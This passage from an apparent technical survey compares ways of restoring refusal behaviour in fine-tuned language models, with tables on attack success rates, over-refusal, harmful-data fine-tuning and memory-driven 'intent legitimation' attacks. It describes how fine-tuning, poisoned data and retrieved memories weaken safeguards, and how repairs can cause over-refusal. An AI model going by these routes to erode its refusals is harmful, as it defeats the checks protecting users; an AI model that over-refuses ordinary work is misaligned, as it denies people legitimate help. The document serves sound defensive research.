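| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 25.7% | 56.5 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 27.1% | 58.2 |

The merged models kept most of the refusals but almost none of the accuracy in classifying harm. Their accuracy was well below the 25% expected from guessing, so they probably often failed to give a harm level. The aligned model had the same problem, which means the test partly measures whether a model has learned the answer format. This makes the low scores weaker evidence that the merged models could no longer recognize harm.

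The merged models separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts much better than the aligned model did, but they also refused 19% to 27% of the harmless prompts, up from 7%. The jailbreak figures alone don't include this increase, so a repair's over-refusal rate should always appear beside its attack success rate.

Choudhary and colleagues explain the imbalance mainly by the size of the two updates. The refusal model had trained on about 262,000 examples and the classifier on 9,000, and the refusal update was four to five times as large in every layer. The two updates were almost perpendicular, so they weren't simply canceling each other. An equal blend halves both, which leaves the refusal update just as dominant. TIES favors larger changes by design, and where the two updates conflicted in direction, it followed the refusal update 73.5% of the time.

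A further experiment supports only part of this explanation. When they retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples, the linear, SLERP and TIES merges still classified at most 10.5% of prompts correctly. DARE-TIES reached 20.0%, but its jailbreak refusals fell to 29.2%, about the aligned model's level. The model may lose its classification ability whenever the classification update is applied at half strength, whatever the other update does. Testing that update alone at half strength would settle this. The result still gives anyone adding a safety vector to a personalized model a reason to compare the lengths of γv and Δ in each layer first. If the safety vector is several times longer, it may overwhelm what the user taught the model.

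Models seem to represent the decision to refuse separately from the recognition of harm. *LLM-VA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the direction for deciding to answer is nearly perpendicular to the direction for judging a request safe. A repair that changes only the decision can make a model refuse more without making it better at judging requests. The method in *LLM-VA* edits the weights so that the decision depends on the judgment. Across 12 models, it handled the trade-off between jailbreaks and over-refusal better than the best rival method and preserved about 96% of the models' usefulness.

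Some repairs have made models over-refuse. Chhabra and colleagues found that SafeMERGE raised refusals of ordinary instructions by 11 to 19 points, although they were comparing it with their own method and may not have found its best settings. Arazzi and colleagues found that their aggressive translator caused knowledge losses ranging from 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-7B to 43.3 on Mistral-7B, which they attribute to over-refusal rather than wrong answers.

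### Damage that distorts the safety score

A model too damaged to write a coherent answer can seem safe because it can't give useful instructions for a crime. Damage can also make a model seem dangerous, as when Llama Guard marked single-letter answers as unsafe in experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues. To check whether the answers to their 1,840 harmful questions were coherent, they measured the answers' perplexity with GPT-2 and found that measured harm tended to rise with perplexity.

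A repair can look safer than it is if it also makes the model's answers more coherent. Llama Guard judged 27.0% of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers harmful before fine-tuning and 48.7% after training on multiple-choice science questions. The safest version of Safe LoRA reduced this to 4.5%. But Safe LoRA also made answers more coherent after this kind of training, so some of the apparent gain in safety probably came from giving the judge proper sentences to assess. The science test did not reveal the incoherence because it required only a letter, and accuracy rose from 78.2% to 86.9% with fine-tuning.

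The direction of the error depends on the judge. A judge that checks for refusal phrases counts a stray letter as a successful attack. One that checks for harmful content should count it as safe, but Llama Guard often did not. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of the answers to the safety questions themselves. This would expose many broken answers, but an answer that repeats one fluent sentence can have low perplexity, so someone should also read a sample.

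Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) describe an example of such repetition in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, which introduces SafeTune, a software library for measuring and repairing lost safety. They tested it on a medical assistant they had fine-tuned on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. When they asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a dispensing cabinet without leaving a record, the assistant repeated a stock sentence about regulations, neither helping nor refusing. After repair, it refused clearly.

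They tried three repairs on this assistant, each at a strength chosen to suit it. The first simply adds a safety vector.

| Medical assistant | Refusals, HarmBench | Refusals, AdvBench | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| Safety vector, strength 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| RESTA, strength 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
| SafeMERGE | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

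SafeMERGE did best but recovered only about half of the lost refusals on HarmBench. RESTA seemed to help slightly on HarmBench and hurt on AdvBench. In a separate run, applying the safety vector at full strength cut refusals to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%. A provider who looked only at refusals might conclude the correction was too weak and strengthen it.

Damage to the model can't explain every successful repair. In Farn and colleagues' experiments, blending also restored much of the Llama models' ability to follow precise instructions, which a broken model could hardly do. But one repair in Seth and colleagues' comparison of many methods left a model unable to solve any school mathematics problem, and they noticed only because they tested ability as well as safety.

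### Harm without a harmful request

SafeTune's other case study is an assistant that judges credit risk. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,035 loan decisions, then tested it on ordinary harmful requests and on prompts designed to draw out unfair lending decisions. On the lending prompts, they measured how often the assistant refused and how often it justified a decision by a protected characteristic such as sex or religion.

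| Credit assistant | Harmful requests refused | Unfair-lending prompts refused | Biased justifications | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% | 0.341 |
| Fine-tuned | 87.5% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.524 |
| Repaired | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% | 0.616 |
| Repaired and steered | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 0.622 |

The repaired assistant refused harmful requests more often than the aligned model, but it gave biased justifications in 91.7% of its responses to the lending prompts, compared with 66.7% for the aligned model. Steering, which adjusts the model's activations while it runs, lowered the rate to 83.3%. Stronger steering in later layers made the assistant's work much worse. Seth and colleagues also filtered the final answers but did not measure the filter's effect separately.

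The lending percentages are all consistent with a test of 24 prompts. If there were 24, the repair prevented one biased justification and added one refusal, so it may have had no real effect on bias. Fine-tuning would have added seven biased answers, raising the rate from 66.7% to 95.8%, which is less likely to be due to chance.

The repair can't be blamed for all of this, because the aligned model was already biased in two thirds of its answers, and moving a model back toward it cannot be expected to do better. Refusals can also carry over to specialist requests that a repair never used, as they did when SPECTRA repaired the Gemma finance model, but those were requests that the model should have refused. A lender wants its assistant to assess an application without considering the applicant's religion, and refusal rates don't measure whether it does. In Zhou and Rodolà's diluted adapters,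 bad medical advice outlasted bad advice on general questions, which raises a similar concern.

### The measurements a claim of restored safety needs

"Restored" implies a comparison, so the provider should run every test on the aligned, fine-tuned and repaired models, with the same prompts, judge and settings. The smallest set of tests that covers the problems above has five parts.

| Measurement | Mistake it guards against |
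|---|---|
| ASR on plain harmful requests, including some from the user's field | Missing an ordinary loss of refusals |
| ASR under two different kinds of attack, with any search run afresh on each model | Relying on refusals that are easy to get around |
| Refusals of harmless requests, both ordinary and dangerous-sounding | Counting over-refusal as safety |
| The task score, and a sample of the safety answers read by a person | Counting damage as safety or danger |
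| Harmful content in the ordinary work the model will do | Missing harm that refusals cannot prevent |

The provider also has to decide in advance how much worse than the aligned model the repaired one may be, and a smaller margin takes more requests to test. Suppose the two models get different verdicts on 10% of requests, with neither safer overall. With 95% confidence, a test of 50 requests can then rule out an increase in ASR of more than about 7 points, and a test of 400 can rule out an increase of more than about 3. At the 3.5 minutes per request that GCG took Ma and colleagues, 400 requests would take about a day per model on one graphics processor. That is practical for a shared safety vector or a sample of adapters, but not for every user's adapter.

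A model that passes all five comparisons is about as safe as its aligned version on the harms tested, but it may still not be safe enough to release. The aligned Qwen model gave harmful answers to nearly half of the requests under the GCG attack, so a perfectly repaired model would do the same.

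## When restoration fails and when retraining does better

Many of the best results for weight repairs come from models that had lost little safety. Seth and colleagues used SafeTune, their software library, to compare mild losses with severe ones. They fine-tuned four aligned models with LoRA for one pass through harmless data on up to five subjects, producing 16 fine-tuned models. They averaged each model's refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests. The subject columns show the change in this average in percentage points.

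| Model | Aligned refusal rate | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medical | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

All but one of the models refused less often, but the subject of the training data poorly predicted how much less. Training on code lowered the smaller Llama model's refusal rate by 64.5 points and Qwen's by almost nothing. Mathematics did the least damage here but the most in the experiments of Alssum and colleagues. Refusal rates also varied between test lists. The medical version of the larger Llama model refused 79.5% of HarmBench requests but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench. A provider therefore has to measure each model on more than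 one list before choosing a repair.

Seth and colleagues compared three kinds of remedy on four of these models. The first adds a safety vector, which here is the weight change that extra safety training makes to the aligned model. The second, constrained retraining, repeats the fine-tuning from the aligned model with a safeguard against losing refusals. The third, unlearning, trains the fine-tuned model further to make harmful answers less likely. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

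| Model and data | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Safety vector | Constrained retraining | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3 | 77.5 | 96.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3 | 51.9 | 72.8 | 93.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3 | 51.1 | 71.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1 | 13.6 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 99.1 |

The safety vector raised the refusal rate of each of the three larger Llama models by about 20 points. Mathematics training had lowered the rate by only 2.8 points, so the repair left it 16 points above the aligned model's. After law and code training, the repaired models were still 7 to 9 points below the aligned model. In RESTA's derivation, γ was larger than κ after mathematics training and smaller after law and code. A stronger correction might have closed the remaining gap, but too strong a correction can do damage, since the same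 kind of vector at full strength ruined SafeTune's medical assistant.

The comparison favors retraining after severe damage, but it is uneven because constrained retraining started from the aligned model and never had to repair the damage that the other two remedies faced. Each figure also comes from a single run. The seven test sets contain only requests that a model should refuse, so a refusal rate of 99.1%, compared with 78.1% for the aligned version of the same model, could include a good deal of over-refusal. Constrained retraining also isn't reliable in general. Seth and colleagues tried seven other methods of this kind across model families and found that they barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning, with refusal rates at or below 22%.

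### Harmful training data

The behavior that training rewards tends to outlast the side effects of training, so harmful training data are a harder test for a weight repair. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B on three collections of harmful examples, then tested several repairs. RESTA restored the Llama model's safety almost completely after training on 100 examples, but hardly helped after 500 or 1,000. The collections also differed in content, so the number of examples may not be the only reason.

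A stronger correction can make models trained on harmless data worse at their tasks. As Li and colleagues increased RESTA's strength, the share of safe answers from a model trained on 500 harmful examples rose from 10.5% to 74.4%. The same increase cut the score for summarizing conversations from 50.4% to 6.3% for a model trained on another user's harmless data. A provider that can't tell the two users apart therefore can't choose a strength that works well for both.

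Restoring safety without losing task performance is also difficult when the fine-tuning data are mixed. Li and colleagues combined ordinary task examples with the 500 harmful ones and applied Safe LoRA and a related method, Safe Delta. On Llama, Safe Delta made 98% of answers safe after fine-tuning on the mathematics mixture, but accuracy on mathematics fell from 40% to 2%. Safe LoRA made 83% safe after fine-tuning on the summarizing mixture, but the summarizing score fell from 47% to 8%. Li and colleagues suspect that mixed data produce a larger update, which leads Safe Delta to suppress more of it.

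Some weight repairs work even after fine-tuning on harmful data. Yang and colleagues' stepwise restoration succeeded on 100 poisoned models, perhaps because it recalculates which weights to restore after each round instead of applying a correction fixed in advance.

### Faults in the reference model

Interpolation is unlikely to fix a weakness the aligned model already has. In *Safety at One Shot*, aligned Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 23.6% of requests before fine-tuning and to 34.5% after fine-tuning on harmless database queries. Fully restoring the aligned weights would therefore remove less than a third of the fine-tuned model's harmful answers. Using a different set of questions in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) judged more than half of the same aligned model's answers unsafe, compared with 2% for aligned Gemma-2-9B.

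A safety vector made by subtracting a less safe copy from the aligned model has a similar limit, because it contains only refusals that the aligned model already had. Merging with another user's model doesn't help if that model has the same fault, as Zhou and Rodolà found with pairs of misaligned adapters. The aligned model itself needs more safety training, preferably before anyone builds adapters on it.

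The reference weights may also be missing or wrong. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model may not know which release it came from. If they blend it with some other model θ_R instead of the true aligned model, the result is

θ_R + λ(θ_F − θ_R) = θ_A + λΔ + (1 − λ)(θ_R − θ_A)

The last term is the error, and it grows as λ falls, so a stronger repair mixes in more of the wrong model. If θ_R is the pretrained model, the blend loses alignment training along with the fine-tuning. If the two models have layers of different sizes, their weights cannot be subtracted.

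Customers who use a model only through an online service cannot edit its weights. Seth and colleagues recommend steering and output filters when weights are locked, but steering requires access to the model's activations, which such services rarely give. Some services do let customers fine-tune. *Safety at One Shot* reports that GPT-4.1's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0% to 12.4% after fine-tuning on database queries, and returned to 0% after brief training on ten safety examples, the fewest the service allowed.

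### Personalization that continues after the repair

A weight repair does nothing to restrain later training. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, argue that providers will keep updating customized models with new data, and that each update can weaken refusals again. Repeating the repair has a cost of its own. Suppose a provider interpolates after every update and then continues training from the repaired model. If the first two updates are Δ₁ and Δ₂, the model after two repairs is

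θ_A + λ²Δ₁ + λΔ₂

If each repair keeps a fraction λ of the model's weight changes since alignment, only λⁿ of the first update remains after n repairs. At λ = 0.7, that is 17% after five rounds, unless later training reinforces it. Adding a safety vector at strength γ in each of five rounds amounts to adding it once at 5γ. A provider can avoid both problems by continuing to train an unrepaired copy and repairing only the version that users talk to. However, the unrepaired copy may become less safe with each update and eventually need a repair suited to severe damage.

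SafeGene is meant to make repeated repair take little work. Wang and colleagues start with a deliberately weakened copy of the aligned model and train a safety adapter that makes it answer like the original. They keep the adapter only in layers that respond more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones. They can then add it to any model fine-tuned from the same aligned version, using a few safety examples from the new field to set the adapter's strength in each layer.

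Across five models and four tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate (ASR) from 32.2% to 39.9%. SafeGene lowered it to 28.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 90%. On Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over two lists of requests, SafeGene lowered ASR from 47.5% to 33.8%, compared with 37.8% for SafeMERGE and 40.6% for Safe LoRA at their default settings. Leaving every layer at full strength raised ASR by only 1.0 to 1.6 points, so a provider could probably skip adjusting the strength of the layers.

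The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. The main judge rated about 43% of the fine-tuned Qwen models' answers harmful, while a second judge found only 80 harmful answers in a sample of 2,400. Both judges found fewer harmful answers after the repair. Wang and colleagues showed that one adapter can serve several tasks, but they fine-tuned a fresh model for each task and did not test successive updates to one model.

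Zhang and colleagues tested repeated repairs by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alternately on deliberately unsafe answers and safe ones, five times each. Retraining on safe answers worked well at first, but the model tended to be less safe after each later round. Its general ability declined modestly. The harmful training also lost some of its effect, so neither kind of training could fully undo the other. Ordinary personalization should be gentler, but these results are a reason not to assume that later repairs will work as well as the first.

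### Personalization held in memory

Many assistants personalize their answers without changing any weights. They store notes from past conversations and add the relevant ones to the prompt. This can still make an assistant less safe, but interpolation can't restore its safety because there is no fine-tuning shift to undo.

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called PS-Bench to measure how memory affects the attack success rate (ASR). The researchers gave assistants harmless conversation histories from ten invented users and sent the assistants the same harmful requests with and without three retrieved memories. Memory increased ASR in all 25 combinations of five language models and five memory systems, with relative increases of 15.8% to 243.7%.

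| Model | ASR without memory | ASR with memory, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

Guo and colleagues call the cause intent legitimation: a user's history makes a harmful request look innocent. In one example, an assistant that remembered a user's hiking trips treated a dangerous request about fire as a question about campfires. When the researchers added conversations on a single theme, such as money worries, ASR rose mainly for harmful requests on a matching subject. This suggests that the content of the memories matters more than the extra text. Memories also shifted Qwen3-8B's activations on harmful requests toward those on harmless ones.

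Adding a safety vector to the unchanged aligned model might offset some of this but would also make it more cautious with users who have no such memories. Guo and colleagues instead had the assistant look for memories that might seem to justify a request, then reminded it not to use personal information as an excuse for unsafe help. With GPT-4o-mini, this reduced ASR by about 27% on average across three memory systems. For two of the systems, ASR fell below its level without memory, and the assistant remembered users' details about as well as before. For the third, its score for remembering them fell from 30.0 to 24.4.

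Some assistants will have both a personal adapter and a memory. A provider that repairs the adapter but tests it without the memory could easily overestimate how safe the assistant is in use.

### The case for brief retraining

A safety vector's direction and length are fixed before anyone sees the damaged model. Retraining works from the damaged model's own answers, so it can keep correcting the model until the refusals return. Supporters of retraining argue that this makes it better suited to severe damage, and that it can be quick.

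*Safety at One Shot* retrains with the least data. It trains the damaged model for ten passes on a single example, a request for help getting past security checks paired with a short refusal. An algorithm picks the example from 256 candidates. On a Llama-2-7B-Chat model fine-tuned to write database queries, this reduced ASR from 15.4% to 0%, left the task score at 99.4% and took one or two minutes. A method that instead resets some weights to their aligned values reduced ASR to 2.1%, lowered the task score to 96.8% and took 80 minutes.

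The choice of safety example matters. After Llama-2 was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, retraining it on one refusal about malware left its ASR at 16.4%, while retraining it on a general refusal brought the ASR to zero. Adding more safety examples improved safety little and noticeably reduced task performance. The experiments didn't test for over-refusal, an obvious risk when a model sees the same refusal ten times. However, scores for general conversation stayed the same, so the model can't have been refusing everything.

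One-example training did much worse when Li and colleagues tested it. The table shows the percentage of safe answers after training on 100, 500 and 1,000 harmful examples, and how long each repair took per user on Llama.

| Repair | Llama (100 / 500 / 1,000) | Qwen (100 / 500 / 1,000) | Seconds per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 / 10 / 11 | 3 / 5 / 2 | – |
| RESTA | 99 / 15 / 8 | 10 / 3 / 3 | 6.7 |
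| EnchTable | 100 / 16 / 10 | 10 / 21 / 4 | 430.3 |
| Safe LoRA | 18 / 8 / 23 | 4 / 53 / 38 | 123.1 |
| One-example training | 100 / 67 / 13 | 36 / 53 / 2 | 15.0 |
| TRACE | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0.4 |

*Safety at One Shot* reports full recovery even after 1,000 harmful examples, so the two sets of results conflict. Li and colleagues used different harmful data, safety tests and training settings, any of which might explain the conflict. One-example training also cut the accuracy of a harmless Llama model on database queries from 81% to 19%. Until someone reconciles these findings, a provider should test the method on its own models before relying on it.

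TRACE combines retraining with merging. Li and colleagues alternate between two steps on a copy of the aligned model. They first fine-tune the copy a little on a mixture of harmful and ordinary data, which makes it less safe. They then freeze it and train a LoRA adapter that makes the damaged copy refuse harmful requests and still do ordinary tasks. Each round damages the copy further, so the adapter has to work on an increasingly unsafe model. The provider can add the finished adapter, a safety vector, to any user's model at full strength.

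Training the adapter on progressively damaged copies of the model seems to be essential. In a later test, 16% of answers were safe with an adapter trained only on the undamaged aligned model, and 9% with one trained only on the most damaged copy, compared with 100% for the full method. The full method also kept task scores within 1.7 points of the unrepaired models' scores, even after training on mixed data, where at least 94% of answers were safe.

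These are the best results of any repair in the comparison, but every model in the safety tests had been trained on harmful examples. The results therefore don't show what TRACE does for a model that lost refusals through harmless training, which is the case that matters most for personalization. Li and colleagues trained the adapter to give the same one-sentence refusal to every harmful request, and they acknowledge that they did not test over-refusal or ambiguous requests.

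Longer retraining carries risks too. Zhang and colleagues compared six training methods for restoring safety. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the safer of two answers, was usually the most effective, but it noticeably reduced Llama's general ability. Retraining can also harm a model that doesn't need it. Gemma-2-9B had resisted most attempts to make it unsafe, but three of the six methods made it less safe.

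### Cost, data and speed

Supporters of merging can reply that their repairs are faster and need less data. On SafeTune's medical assistant, adding a safety vector took 2.9 seconds and SafeMERGE took 4.3 seconds, while constrained retraining takes hours. Constrained retraining also needs the user's original data, which a provider may have promised not to keep. Unlearning needs a collection of harmful material to train against, so someone has to identify the harm in advance.

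The speed argument for merging is weaker against the newer methods. At the speeds Li and colleagues measured, repairing 10,000 users' models would take about 19 hours with RESTA, 42 hours with one-example training and 50 days with EnchTable. TRACE would take an hour and a half, including 21 minutes to train the adapter. The simplest form of merging is still the fastest, because interpolating a LoRA adapter means changing one number.

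Interpolation is also easy to reverse, whereas retraining produces a new model that may have new faults. In SafeTune's mild case, a quick vector addition raised refusals slightly more than either form of retraining. TRACE's results are compatible with merging too. When Li and colleagues used TRACE's adapter as RESTA's safety vector, safe answers rose from 74.4% to 97.8% and the task score rose from 6.3% to 46.3% at the best setting shared by a harmful and a harmless user. RESTA did poorly in that test mostly because of how its vector was made.

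### Choosing a first repair

Seth and colleagues recommend first considering what the provider can change (the training run, the finished weights or neither), then trying repairs that need fewer resources before those that need more. They based this advice on models they had damaged themselves, and they don't know whether it holds for models that other people have fine-tuned. The table adds the severity and source of the damage.

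| Situation | Sensible first repair |
|---|---|
| The model refuses about as well as its aligned version | None |
| Mild loss from harmless data, with the aligned weights available | Interpolation, lowering λ until the model meets the safety threshold |
| Mild loss in many adapters built on one aligned model | A shared safety vector, with its strength tested on a sample of adapters |
| Severe loss, with the training data available | Fine-tuning again from the aligned model with safety examples mixed in |
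| Severe loss, with only the finished model available | Brief retraining or an adapter like TRACE's, followed by a test for over-refusal |
| Harmful examples in the training data | Removing them and fine-tuning again from the aligned model |
| An aligned model that fails the same safety tests | More safety training for the aligned model, or a different model |
| Missing or uncertain aligned weights | Brief retraining, through the provider's fine-tuning service if necessary |
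| Frequent updates with new user data | A reusable safety adapter, added to a copy of the latest unrepaired model |
| Personalization held in memory | A check on retrieved memories before the model answers |
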